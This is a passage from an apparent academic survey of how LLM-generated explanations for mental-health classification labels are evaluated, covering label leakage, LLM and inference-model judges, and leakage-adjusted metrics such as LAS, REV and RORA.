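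A researcher can separate some of these causes. If the score is still rising as they add training explanations, the classifier needs more data. If people who read only the explanations also confuse "school" with "work", the problem is the labels or explanations with too little detail to distinguish them, not the network.

No average, high or low, identifies the faulty explanations. For that, a researcher needs "out-of-fold" predictions, which the five-part split described earlier provides. For each explanation, the classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the useful number is the one it gives to the label actually attached:

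pᵢ = P(labelᵢ | explanationᵢ), from a classifier trained without the fold containing i.

Sorting by pᵢ puts the most suspicious pairs first. Suppose that 85 of Dreaddit's 2,837 training explanations (3%) are mismatched at random. Suppose also that the classifier gives the attached label a probability below one half for 90% of the mismatched explanations and, wrongly, for 4% of the sound ones. It would then flag about 77 real mismatches and 110 false alarms. An expert who read these 187 explanations, 7% of the training set, would find 90% of the mismatches.

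All six explanations for a MultiWD post should go in the same fold. Otherwise, a classifier could train on near-copies of the explanations it is meant to assess. Shelat and colleagues keep all posts by one author together for this reason.

Out-of-fold predictions, like the average, miss systematic mismatches. A classifier that has learned the pattern gives mismatched pairs a high pᵢ, so they never reach the expert's list. In a dataset with 95% of its labels reversed, the list would consist mostly of the few pairs whose labels were not reversed.

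A simpler way to check single items is to search for fixed phrases. Hu and colleagues searched ChatGPT's explanations for "written by the same author" or "written by different authors" and dropped those that disagreed with the assigned label. Because the phrases have a fixed meaning, every item in a reversed dataset would fail. But the search checks only the verdict stated in the explanation, and the reasons given might not support it.

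### Inference models as judges

A classifier that was never trained on the explanation-label pairs cannot learn their faults. One candidate is a natural language inference model trained on large, general collections of sentence pairs. A researcher could test support by giving the model the explanation as the premise and the label as the hypothesis, written as a sentence such as "The poster suffers from stress." On the reversed dataset, the model should classify nearly every pair as a contradiction.

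*Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), another study of suicide risk, notes that written-out labels have the advantage of keeping their meaning explicit. Shelat and colleagues measured this benefit when classifying posts. Their model scored 0.38 when it learned the 24 factors from examples alone and 0.62 when it also received each factor's definition from the annotators' manual. They trained both versions on the labelled posts, so this isn't a test of an untrained judge, but it shows that the definitions carry useful information.

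The approach depends on having a specific definition. When Shelat and colleagues tried the same method to find the passages that justify a risk level, they had only a general description of what counts as evidence. The method scored 0.48, while an ordinary model that marks the relevant words scored 0.78. The IMHI labels "others" (in SAD) and "none" (in SWMH) would pose a similar problem because they are defined mostly by what they exclude.

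Entailment is also a stricter relation than support. Fewer shifts, unpaid rent and a sleepless night are evidence of stress, but a person could have all three and stay calm. An inference model may therefore correctly output "neutral" for a good explanation, and it is more likely to output "entailment" when the explanation simply states the label.

The best-known use of an inference model in this field tests something else. Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, describe a competition in which teams received the Reddit posts of 125 people, together with each person's suicide risk level, and had LLMs summarise the evidence for that level. Two graduate students in clinical psychology wrote reference summaries. An inference model then compared each sentence s of a team's summary S with each sentence g of the reference summary G:

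consistency = average over all pairs (s, g) of [1 − P(s contradicts g)].

The teams' best results ranged from 0.873 to 0.979. The formula does not include the risk level, so the score measures whether a text avoids contradicting an expert's text, not whether it supports a label. "The poster has a job and a sister" would probably score well, since it contradicts almost nothing an expert might write.

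Averaging over all pairs also hides serious errors. Suppose both summaries have five sentences and one of the team's flatly contradicts one of the expert's, for example by denying a suicide attempt. If the other 24 pairs contain no contradiction, the consistency is 24/25, or 0.96, which would have been a respectable result in the competition. Chim and colleagues report a second score, which averages each sentence's worst contradiction. That score would be 0.20, among the worst results submitted.

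Chim and colleagues expected some contradictions that were not errors, since a good summary can mention both what raises the risk and what lowers it. "He has stopped answering his friends" and "His sister visits every week" may both be true and relevant, yet the classifier may give the pair a high probability of contradiction. Average consistency was lower for people at lower risk. Chim and colleagues suggest that the signs of lower risk are subtler and that protective factors are harder to describe. If so, the classifier would make more errors on some labels than on others.

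Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, report that for 14 of the 125 people, their submitted system took evidence from other posts by the same person and left at least one of the test posts unused. The average consistency for these people was the same, to two decimal places, as for everyone else. People may well describe their troubles similarly in different posts, but the score may also barely respond to which posts a summary draws on. Fourteen cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

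Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) compared 13 models as candidate inference judges, using sentence pairs where at least 80% of human annotators agreed on the answer. It then tested the chosen judge on explanations that people and LLMs had designed to fool it, and the judge rejected almost all of them. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable on general text, but a test on mental health posts would need its own adversarial examples, such as a list of real symptoms attached to the wrong disorder.

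### Prompted LLMs as judges

A prompted LLM can handle weaker forms of support than entailment, because the prompt can describe the relation in ordinary words. In *SMARTER*, GPT-4o-mini received only the predicted label and the explanation, and it found contradictions in 0.4% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. Because it never trained on these pairs, it should reject reversed labels. But its prompt defines an entailing explanation as one that "supports and is faithful to the predicted label". GPT-4o-mini could assess only support, not faithfulness, because a label and an explanation don't show how the model reached its answer.

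GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of 0.92 on 150 random cases, but this is limited evidence that GPT-4o-mini catches bad explanations. More than 96% of explanations passed, so a random sample of 150 would contain only about three or four failures. A kappa of 0.92 would result, for instance, if both rejected the same six explanations, disagreed on one and accepted the other 143. The sample would then show that GPT-4o-mini rarely rejects sound explanations, but only seven cases would test whether it catches bad ones. If it missed one of the seven, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

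Different LLMs can also give different verdicts. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) examines how storing models at lower numerical precision affects their explanations, using three LLMs as judges. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's trustworthiness scores correlated strongly (0.86), but Gemma3-27B's had almost no correlation with either. All three agreed moderately or strongly on coherence. No judge's scores correlated significantly with human participants' scores. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), which implies only about a dozen data points, so the test could have missed a real relationship. Support is a narrower question than trustworthiness, and judges may agree on it more readily, but researchers should check this with at least two models.

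*EVADE* (2025) has LLMs explain labels for sentence pairs and then rate their own explanations from 0 to 1 on how well each justifies its label. The ratings are meant to find individual labelling errors, which the recovery score cannot do by itself. Showing an LLM the other models' explanations barely changed its average rating, except for one small model. *EVADE* notes that such stable ratings may be less sensitive to the difference between valid and invalid explanations for the same label. A model is also likely to rate its explanations with the same misconceptions that produced them. If it explains a label by taking a sister's kind words as proof that the poster feels reassured, it will probably accept that reasoning when it rates the explanation.

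Instructions matter too, because "consistency" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models* (2024), from one of the CLPsych teams, prompts an LLM to rate a summary's consistency from 1 to 10, but defines consistency as how far the posts entail the summary's statements. A summary could therefore score 10 by describing the posts accurately, even if it didn't support the assigned risk level.

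The expert-written explanations could help here. Pairing each one with every wrong label would produce known mismatches. SAD's 35 explanations and nine labels would yield 280 of them, probably many more failures than *SMARTER*'s random sample contained. Someone would first have to remove the pairs where the wrong label fits as well as the right one, such as an explanation about lost shifts and unpaid rent that is moved from "work" to "finance". The share of the remaining pairs that a judge accepts would be a direct estimate of its false-positive rate.

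## Explanations that state the label they are meant to support

The explanation "The poster suffers from stress" reveals the label "Yes" but gives no reason for it. Researchers call this label leakage, which occurs when an explanation names its label or uses wording tied to it. An explanation can leak its label and also give reasons for it, and the recovery score doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the leak or the reasons.

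### How an explanation gives its label away

The expert-written examples that Yang and colleagues put in ChatGPT's prompts already reveal their labels in several ways. Some name the label. For instance, the explanation for an SWMH example labelled "suicide" cites the word "suicidal" as evidence that the person is struggling with suicidal ideation.

Other explanations paraphrase the label. In a MultiWD example labelled "Yes" for the spiritual dimension, the explanation describes the writer's search for meaning and purpose, which is close to a definition of spiritual wellness.

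Negation reveals labels such as "No" and "none". The explanation for an IRF example labelled "No" is that the post "does not directly indicate any feelings of burden". The explanation for a CAMS example labelled "none" rules out each of the other causes. This is hard to avoid when explaining "none", because the label means that no other label applies.

The leaks that are hardest to notice are habits of wording or length that happen to go with one class. The words "immediately suggests that the person is struggling with suicidal" occur in both the SWMH example and a T-SID example about a different post. A classifier could learn to treat "immediately suggests" as a sign of the suicide label. According to the MentaLLaMA project's README, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, a single expert wrote all 350 expert explanations. That person's habits could therefore appear in the prompts,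 ChatGPT's imitations and the expert-written test set. Length could also reveal the label if explanations for "No" tend to be shorter because there are fewer symptoms to list.

Some explanations reveal very little about their label. One Dreaddit explanation for "No" opens by describing the poster's frustration and disappointment with someone who asked for help. A reader who saw only this might well guess "Yes". Explanations like this would test a classifier properly, but nobody has reported how common they are among the 105,000 explanations.

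Testing on the expert-written set cannot rule out leakage, because the experts' explanations also state the labels. A classifier that relied on stated labels could still score above 94% on that set.

### Answers on the wrong side of the marker

Splitting a response at the word "Reasoning:" separates the label from the explanation only if the answer appears before that word and is not repeated after it. The README shows a response from the 33-billion-parameter MentaLLaMA model to a post about feeling numb and dead inside. The response begins "Reasoning: Yes, the poster suffers from depression. Reasoning:" and then gives the reasons. Splitting at the first "Reasoning:" leaves the label field empty and puts the answer in the explanation. Splitting at the second would remove the answer sentence from the explanation, but the remaining text still uses the word "depression" four times, each time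 to link a symptom to the condition.

Another MentaLLaMA response in the README, about a poster whose sister has ovarian cancer, has no marker and ends with "making health issues the most appropriate label in this case". A third response gives "work" as the cause of stress before the marker, then repeats after it that work is the primary cause.

These responses come from models trained on IMHI, not from ChatGPT, so they are only indirect evidence about the explanations in the recovery check. But the models learned from ChatGPT's explanations, and ChatGPT also put answers after the marker. Its response to the post about the closed ramen shops reads "No. Reasoning: Yes." before the explanation continues.

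Experts revised such disputed responses. If an expert changed only the label, from "No" to "Yes", the explanation would then match the label but also leak it by stating it at the start. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the experts changed the label, the explanation or both.

Explanations in the Chinese work also contain their labels. Zhai and colleagues show three models' responses to a post whose writer believes that everyone who loves them will leave. In the response from their own model, MentalGLM, the label "fortune teller error" (predicting a bad future without evidence) appears before the reasoning and again within it. The label "overgeneralization" appears in the first sentence of the responses from GPT-4 and another general model. The keyword search for GPT-4's disagreements could also work only if those explanations contained their verdicts in predictable words.

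### More information than the post contains

Replacing posts with explanations as classifier input raised the score from 39.7 to above 93.5 on CAMS, and from 81.3 to 100 on Chinese suicide risk.

A small example shows why such a gap is suspicious. Suppose 100 posts all mention lost shifts and unpaid rent, and annotators chose "work" for half of them and "finance" for the other half, more or less at random. No classifier could predict these labels from the posts with more than about 50% accuracy. If ChatGPT explained the posts without knowing the labels, a classifier would do no better with its explanations. But if the prompt included the label, ChatGPT could mention only the shifts when the label was "work" and only the rent when it was "finance", and a classifier could then recover every label from the explanations.

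The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let L be the label, X the post and E an explanation written from the post alone. Then

I(L; E) ≤ I(L; X).

Rewriting a text can lose information about the label but cannot add any. Unless the LLM saw the dataset during training, its general knowledge of psychology doesn't change this, because that knowledge includes nothing about how someone labelled a particular post.

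When the prompt includes the label, the inequality no longer has to hold. The total information that the post and the explanation carry about the label can be divided in two ways:

I(L; X) + I(L; E | X) = I(L; E) + I(L; X | E).

Here I(L; E | X) is what the explanation adds about the label for someone who has already read the post. It is zero if the LLM saw only the post. Rearranging gives

I(L; E) − I(L; X) = I(L; E | X) − I(L; X | E) ≤ I(L; E | X).

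If an explanation carries more information about the label than the post does, at least the extra information must have come from outside the post. When the prompt for the explanation included the label, that label is the obvious source.

The next table compares recovery scores with two kinds of score from the posts. The second column gives scores for the LLM that wrote the explanations (ChatGPT for the English datasets, GPT-4 for the Chinese ones), given a few examples but not the label. The third gives scores for the best model of any kind in each team's comparison. All are F1 scores.

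| Dataset | Explaining LLM, from the post | Best model, from the post | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR (depression) | 84.2 | 95.1 | above 93.5 |
| SWMH (conditions) | 60.2 | 75.6 | above 93.5 |
| CAMS (causes) | 44.5 | 47.6 | above 93.5 |
| SOS-HL-1K (suicide risk) | 75.8 | 85.1 | 100 |
| SocialCD-3K (distortions) | 40.4 | 74.9 | 99.6 |

A classifier's score only approximates the information in a text. A better model may extract more information from the same posts. On CAMS, for example, MentalRoBERTa scored 47.6, compared with 39.7 for the closely related MentalBERT. An explanation can also make explicit what a small network would miss, such as that the writer of the invented post nods only to end the conversation. This could raise a weak classifier's score without adding any information.

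Explanations that state their label probably don't account for much of the gap on CAMS, though. None of the 15 models Yang and colleagues tried on CAMS scored above 47.6, and ChatGPT scored 44.5. If ChatGPT usually couldn't identify the right cause without help, its explanations could hardly have made that cause clear.

The experts' corrections complicate the comparison further, because the post-only scores may have been measured against the original labels and the recovery scores against the corrected ones. But ChatGPT agreed with more than 90% of the CAMS labels, and GPT-4 with 95% of the suicide risk labels. Corrections on that scale could explain about ten of the 54 points on CAMS and five of the 19 on suicide risk.

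The absence of a gap, by contrast, proves little. On DR, a model can predict the label about as well from the post as from the explanation, even though ChatGPT was given the label there too. In some systems a gap is impossible. In *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (2024), a conventional classifier decides from a user's posts whether the user is depressed, and an LLM is then given the verdict and explains it. The posts already contain all the information about the verdict, so even an explanation that repeated it in every sentence could not predict it better than they do. In *A Dual-Prompting for Interpretable Mental Health Language Models*, the prompt also includes the answer, but that answer is an assigned suicide risk level rather than one computed from the posts, so a gap could appear.

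A gap also doesn't show how the label affected the explanation. In the example of the 100 posts, each explanation gives a relevant reason and none names its label. ChatGPT used the label only to choose which reason to mention.

### Why a good explanation may state its label

Leakage is not a fault in itself. Most readers want an explanation to make its conclusion clear, and a clinician who listed symptoms without saying what they pointed to would be less helpful. The response about ovarian cancer describes the diagnosis and the family's distress, identifies health issues as the cause of stress, and notes that the post mentions no other cause. Removing the label would make this explanation harder to follow and would not improve its reasons.

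Sometimes the detail that reveals the label is also a good reason for it. The guidance that Zhai and colleagues used associates high suicide risk with explicit plans, and low risk mainly with emotional distress. "The post mentions no method and no date" therefore clearly indicates the label "low risk", but it is also one of the best reasons for that label, so an explanation that left out all such details would be a poor one.

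When an explanation states a label, a program can also catch any mismatch with the model's final label, without a trained classifier. *READER*, the paper on detecting AI-written text, reports that every explanation it evaluated stated a verdict that matched the model's final verdict.

But a classifier may use only the stated label, and its score would then be just as high if the reasons were bad.

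### Masking and keyword baselines

Researchers could test what a classifier relies on by removing or changing one part of the explanations at a time. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues report doing this, and no one appears to have published such a control for mental health explanations. Research on other subjects shows how these controls work and where they can mislead.

One control is to mask the label words and their synonyms, then train and test the classifier on the masked explanations. *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of LLMs that infer personality from text, replaces masked words with underscores and merges consecutive ones. Substituting ordinary words would introduce new associations, and deleting the masked words would put unrelated words side by side. In mental health explanations, merging the underscores would hide whether a label has one word, such as "work", or two,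 such as "social relationships". If the score stays high after masking, the remaining text is enough to identify the label, whereas a drop means the masked words contributed.

*READER* includes a test like this, in which a simple classifier predicted the verdict, "AI" or "human", from a BERT model's numerical summary of each explanation. Its accuracy was 99.97% on the original explanations and 99.82% after the researchers removed the two label words. Even when the verdict was wrong, the classifier recovered it from 97.8% of the explanations with those words removed.

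*READER* concludes that the explanations contain label-supporting information beyond the label words. They probably do, but the masking was narrow. One explanation for "AI" mentions an "algorithmic tendency", which would remain after the word "AI" was removed. The test rules out complete dependence on two words, but it cannot distinguish reasons from paraphrases of the label. *READER* describes the result as a measure of predictiveness and alignment with the verdict.

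Broader masking can instead remove useful information. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found that some descriptions of legal cases contained the numbers of the statutes a model was supposed to predict. Because people write these references in many ways, masking only the statute numbers was difficult, so the researchers masked every number. This removes the leak, but also dates, ages and sums of money that might matter to the case.

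Masking the label is harder in mental health analysis because the label word is often part of the evidence. In the README's example about work, the post complains of a stressful week at work. If a researcher masks "work", the sentence "The post explicitly mentions work as being stressful" loses its reason along with its label. Masking every "no" and "not" would hide the label in "no sign of stress", but it would also turn "does not sleep" into "does sleep" or something unclear. If the score fell after such masking, the classifier might have relied on the label, or the researcher might have removed the reasons.

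A keyword baseline can test for this problem without altering the explanations. It is a short program that looks for each label's name in a concluding phrase, such as "the primary cause" or "the most appropriate label", and predicts that label. It needs no training and ignores the reasons. If the neural classifier scored 94 and the program scored 90, the 94 would be weak evidence that the classifier used the reasons. If the program scored only 30, explicit naming could not account for the 94, though paraphrases of the label still might. In yes/no tasks such as depression detection, the program also has to detect negation, because explanations for both labels are likely to contain the word "depression".

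The list of phrases has to be long enough to catch the different ways an explanation can state its label. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses text patterns to find final answers in LLMs' written reasoning about mathematics problems. The most common pattern, an answer in a box, accounts for only 46.8% of the matches. For multiple-choice questions, the paper uses an LLM to find the answers instead. The researchers checked their detectors against 205 hand-labelled sentences. A similar detector could also separate explanations that state their label from those that don't, which is the first step in calculating leakage-adjusted metrics.

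### Explanations with a part missing

Another control gives the trained classifier a label without any reasons, then reasons without a label, and finally reasons for one label with a statement of another. The last combination is the most informative, because the two parts point to different answers. For the SAD classifier and the invented post, the test could look like this:

| Explanation | Answer if the classifier follows reasons | Answer if it follows the stated label |
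|---|---|---|
| "The manager has cut the poster's shifts." | work | unclear |
| "Finance is the most appropriate label." | unclear | finance |
| "The manager has cut the poster's shifts. Finance is the most appropriate label." | work | finance |

A researcher could add a wrong concluding sentence to thousands of existing explanations and count how often the classifier changes its answer. This test would take little work because, according to Ecosyste.ms, Yang and colleagues have released all ten of their classifiers and all the test data.

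Researchers can also have an LLM write explanations without the post. Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) ran a control of this kind for image classification in *Instruction Distillation*. Given each training image and its label, a model wrote rules for recognising the class, such as a cat breed or aircraft type. The researchers then repeated the process with the same prompt and label but no image. Without the images, 65.3% of the rules exactly duplicated another rule for the same class, compared with 1.7% with them.

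Yet the rules written from labels alone were almost as useful. When a model used them to help classify new images, its accuracy was only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower than with the original rules. This may be partly because the prompt asked for general rules, not descriptions of particular images. Still, an LLM can evidently write convincing and useful text about a label without seeing the example the text is supposed to be about.

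In mental health, the equivalent prompt would contain "Work. Reasoning:" and no post. ChatGPT might answer, "The poster describes pressure at their job and worries about their performance." The SAD classifier would probably recover "work" from this. If it recovered labels from a set of such explanations as well as from the real ones, explanations could get a high recovery score without the explaining model being given the post. Counting duplicates, as Jindal and colleagues did, would then show how far the real explanations differ from this boilerplate.

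The reverse control keeps the post and removes the label from the prompt. Yang and colleagues already have suitable explanations because, to compare writing quality, they had ChatGPT explain the 350 posts in the expert-written set without the labels, once with expert examples in the prompt and once without. They could run their classifiers on these explanations and compare the predictions with both the dataset's labels and ChatGPT's own answers. If the explanations support ChatGPT's answers, the match with those answers should stay high, while the match with the dataset's labels should fall to about ChatGPT's own accuracy. Each dataset has only 35 such posts, which is too few to detect a small difference but enough to detect a large one on CAMS, where the score could fall from above 94 to somewhere near 44.

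## Measures that discount a stated label

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tested whether a model could predict a label from its explanation alone, the same measurement IMHI made three years later. They interpreted the result in the opposite way. When the model could predict the label, they counted the explanation as leaking it, and they designed a score to correct for the leakage.

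### The same number as a sign of leakage

Hase and colleagues studied how much explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, a property called simulatability. The observer can predict correctly without using the explanation's reasons, since the input may make the answer obvious or the explanation may state it. Counting correct predictions is therefore not enough to measure how much the reasons help.

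They used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, as their observer. If T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone, they classed the explanation as leaking. By this test, about 97% of human explanations leak in e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' collection of sentence pairs, and about 85% leak in CoS-E, where people explain answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the same explanations would be about 97% and 85% consistent with their labels.

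Hase and colleagues expect most explanations to leak and want to measure the value of the remaining content separately. Their test counts an explanation as leaking if a classifier can recover the label from it, whether or not the explanation states the label. "The manager has cut the poster's shifts" names no label, but it would count as leaking because a classifier could easily get "work" from it. The leaking group therefore includes both explanations that state their label and explanations whose reasons clearly point to it, and the recovery score alone cannot distinguish them.

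### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues propose a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). Calculating it for a post x, an explanation e and a label y takes four steps.

1. Train an observer to predict y from x and e together. Remove x or e at random from some training examples, so that the observer also learns to predict from either one alone.
2. For each test example i, compute the gain from the explanation, where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

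   dᵢ = correct(yᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ) − correct(yᵢ | xᵢ)

3. Put the example in the leaking group if the observer predicts yᵢ from eᵢ alone, and in the non-leaking group if it does not.
4. Average the gains within each group, then average the two results:

   LAS = ½ (mean gain, leaking + mean gain, non-leaking)

In the non-leaking group, the explanation alone is not enough to predict the label, so any gain must come from reading it together with the post. Weighting the two groups equally keeps a large leaking group from dominating the result.

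Suppose a researcher applies this to 100 posts and 90 of the explanations leak.

| Group | Posts | Right from the post alone | Right from post and explanation | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | +0.20 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 5 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 79 | 95 | +0.16 |

The recovery score is 90%, and the explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 16 points. LAS is ½ (0.20 − 0.20), which is zero.

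An LAS of zero is fair if the 90 leaking explanations are all like "The poster suffers from stress", because the gain came from stated answers and the reasons misled the observer when it had to use them. But zero is far too low if the 90 give good reasons that fit only one label. LAS also gives each non-leaking explanation nine times the weight of a leaking one, so if the observer had been right about one more of the ten non-leaking posts, LAS would have risen from 0 to 5 points.

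### How LAS compares with human judgement

Hase and colleagues found a real case much like this example. One of their models answered the CoS-E questions and wrote its explanations with the chosen answer as part of the input. T5 could predict 85.58% of the model's answers from the explanations alone and 92.31% from the questions and explanations together, slightly better than the 90.11% for human explanations. Yet the model's LAS was −1.31, compared with 14.73 for the human explanations. Another model wrote an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one. T5 predicted fewer of its answers from the questions and explanations (88.53%), but its LAS was 10.32.

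These figures are not very stable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the −1.31 became 0.32 with one and 6.33 with the other. On e-SNLI, human explanations had a LAS of 4.31 with T5 as the observer and −1.09 with RoBERTa, another language model.

Three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 examples to check whether T5 is a reasonable stand-in for a person. Their judgments of whether an explanation leaked the label matched T5's in 468 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. For the gain on each example, the correlation was only 0.29. T5 did worse with the explanation than without it in 85 cases, but in 56 of these the explanation made no difference to the human observer. Part of a low LAS can therefore come from T5's limited ability to process an explanation rather than from a fault in the explanation.

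They also collected 902 ratings of explanations from crowd workers. They asked the workers to rate how well each explanation supported its answer, whether or not it was true, and to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. This is close to what Yang and colleagues want to measure. Whether T5 could recover the answer from the explanation alone predicted these ratings better than any other automatic measurement. The gain on each example, which is the basis of LAS, did not predict them well.

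This is some of the best evidence for the recovery score, and it comes from researchers who treat recovery as something to correct for. But the effect is small. On a five-point scale, explanations that gave away the answer averaged 2.58 for CoS-E and 3.21 for e-SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. Some workers may also have given higher ratings for a clearly stated answer, despite the instructions.

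### When almost every explanation leaks

LAS needs a reasonably large non-leaking group. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be misleadingly high if all but one do. Suppose 100 explanations contain only the label, and the observer misreads one of them. For the other 99 posts, the observer predicts the label correctly 66 times from the post alone and 99 times with the explanation added, a mean gain of 0.33. If the misread explanation does not change the observer's prediction for its post, LAS is ½ (0.33 + 0), or about 17 points, even though none of the explanations contains a reason.

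Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, observed something similar with a model trained to explain whether a picture entails or contradicts a sentence. Its explanations had a LAS of 0.047 when it received the picture, the sentence and the label, and 0.068 when it received only the label.

The problem would be serious for IMHI and C-IMHI because their recovery scores are so high. The next table gives the largest non-leaking group that each reported score allows, and the smallest effect that one changed prediction in that group could have on LAS. These figures assume that F1 is roughly equal to accuracy.

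| Dataset | Test explanations | Largest non-leaking group | Effect of one prediction on LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP (depression) | 299 | 19 | 2.6 points |
| DR (depression) | 405 | 26 | 1.9 points |
| CAMS (causes) | 625 | 40 | 1.3 points |
| SWMH (conditions) | 10,882 | 707 | 0.07 points |
| SOS-HL-1K (Chinese suicide risk) | 250 | 0 | LAS undefined |

Only the largest datasets could give a usable result. Running LAS on them would take little extra work, since Yang and colleagues already have a post-only and an explanation-only classifier for each. They would need a third that reads both texts, or a single classifier trained with random removal as in step 1. BERT models read at most 512 word pieces, so long posts would have to be shortened. Reporting the two group averages and the group sizes would be more informative than reporting LAS alone, because readers could see whether a result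 is based on 19 explanations or 700.

Hase and colleagues also designed LAS for explanations of a model's own predictions. The IMHI explanations were generated with the dataset's label already given, so the observer would have to predict that label instead.

### Rationale quality

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use a simpler measure, which they call rationale quality ("rationale" is another word for explanation). It is the accuracy that an explanation adds when a model predicts the correct label y*:

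RQ = accuracy(y* | x, e) − accuracy(y* | x)

Human explanations scored 7.77 points on e-SNLI and 21.26 on CoS-E. Explanations from a model that produced answers and explanations together scored −0.86 and −6.21. A score can be negative even when an explanation supports its label. If the model gives a wrong answer and an explanation that supports it well, the explanation leads the observer away from the correct answer, which lowers rationale quality.

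Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a classifier on human explanations alone, but they interpret its accuracy as a measure of whether explanations are sufficient, meaning that someone could find the answer without the question. Accuracy was 84.84% on CoS-E and rose to 90.42% when the question was added. On a later version of CoS-E, with five possible answers instead of three, it rose from 68.63% to 80.84%. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" supports the answer "have fun", but it was written for someone who has read the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore do not think an explanation must be sufficient, which is another reason not to treat a low recovery score as proof of poor support.

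Rationale quality would be the easiest of these measures to run on IMHI. It needs only the classifier that reads both texts, and wrong answers would not be a problem because ChatGPT was explaining the dataset's labels. But the results would be hard to interpret. Based on Yang and colleagues' scores, the explanations could add at most 5.4 points on DR but would probably add more than 53 on CAMS. The CAMS explanations would then look ten times as good, mainly because the CAMS labels are harder to predict from the posts. The measure also doesn't correct for leakage, so an explanation that only stated the label would earn the highest possible score.

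Chan and colleagues consider that last result correct for a measure of consistency. Their tests use the predicted label itself as the reference explanation, because nothing agrees with a label better than the label itself. A good measure should therefore rate "Yes" above any list of symptoms as an explanation for "Yes". This makes sense if consistency means only agreement, but an explanation can then be consistent with a label without supporting it, since "Yes" gives no reasons. Chan and colleagues accept that their reference explanations reveal very little about how a model or person reasoned, and recommend that future evaluations go beyond consistency.

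Their experiments also show how much such gains depend on the observer's prior knowledge. On e-SNLI, giving the label to a pretrained observer raised its accuracy by 9.10 points. The gain was 54.77 points for an observer trained from scratch, which was much worse at predicting the answer from the sentences alone. They also simulated an observer without pretraining in a test with people, replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet so that "hello" became "ifmmp". For IMHI, an observer without pretraining would lack MentalBERT's knowledge of the forums. But it would also lack any knowledge of depression or stress, and might learn little from the explanations beyond their stock phrases.

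### REV and the restated label

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) credits an explanation only for what it adds beyond a baseline sentence that merely combines the input and the label. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

They train two evaluators to predict the label. One, g′, reads the baseline sentence b, and the other, g, reads both b and the explanation r. The score for one explanation is

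REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b),

where each term uses the probability that the evaluator gives to the label. Suppose g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. If an explanation about cold slowing decay raises this to 0.8, REV is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. An explanation that repeats the baseline scores about zero. One that recommends a warm cupboard might lower the probability to 0.3, for a score of −0.51.

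Chen and colleagues tested REV on 230 commonsense questions with explanations from four sources. Crowd workers judged whether each explanation justified its answer and how much information it added. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the workers, while LAS and rationale quality both swapped the last two. Four sources are too few to prove much, but a second test used 250 explanations by GPT-3. In about 80% of cases, REV was positive when people judged the explanation supportive and not positive when they didn't.

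REV has particular difficulty when labels come from a short, fixed list. The sentence about mushrooms contains the answer but doesn't mark which of its words is the answer, so g′ remains somewhat uncertain. For stress detection, the baseline would be something like "The poster, who has lost shifts and cannot pay the rent, suffers from stress." An evaluator would almost certainly predict "Yes" from that. If g′ gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can score no more than −ln 0.99, or 0.01. Consistent with this, human explanations in Chen and colleagues' results averaged 0.79 on the commonsense questions but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, which has three fixed labels. They attribute the low score to formulaic explanations, but the baselines may also have given away the labels.

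The evaluators also need good explanations to learn from. IMHI has too few by experts, and evaluators trained on ChatGPT's would learn its habits.

A deeper problem is that REV rewards new information. An explanation for a commonsense question should supply a fact the question leaves out, but an explanation for a mental health label should mostly point to evidence already in the post. For example, "The poster has lost shifts and lies awake over the rent" is a good explanation, although it adds almost nothing to the post. An invented symptom could score higher because it would be both new and relevant to the label. Chen and colleagues note that REV does not measure whether an explanation is factual.

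### RORA and the leaking words

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) use a three-stage method to try to find the words that leak the label and train an evaluator not to use them.

1. A small, simple classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Jiang and colleagues calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the whole dataset and mark the words above a threshold. They want a weak classifier here because it should rely on shortcuts, not on reasoning.
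2. A second model fills the marked gaps once for each possible label. The explanation "The main cause of stress is work" might yield versions ending in "finance", "school" and so on, but all of them keep the original label, "work". The marked words then no longer predict the label.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty if it is not equally well suited to each:

   loss = Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

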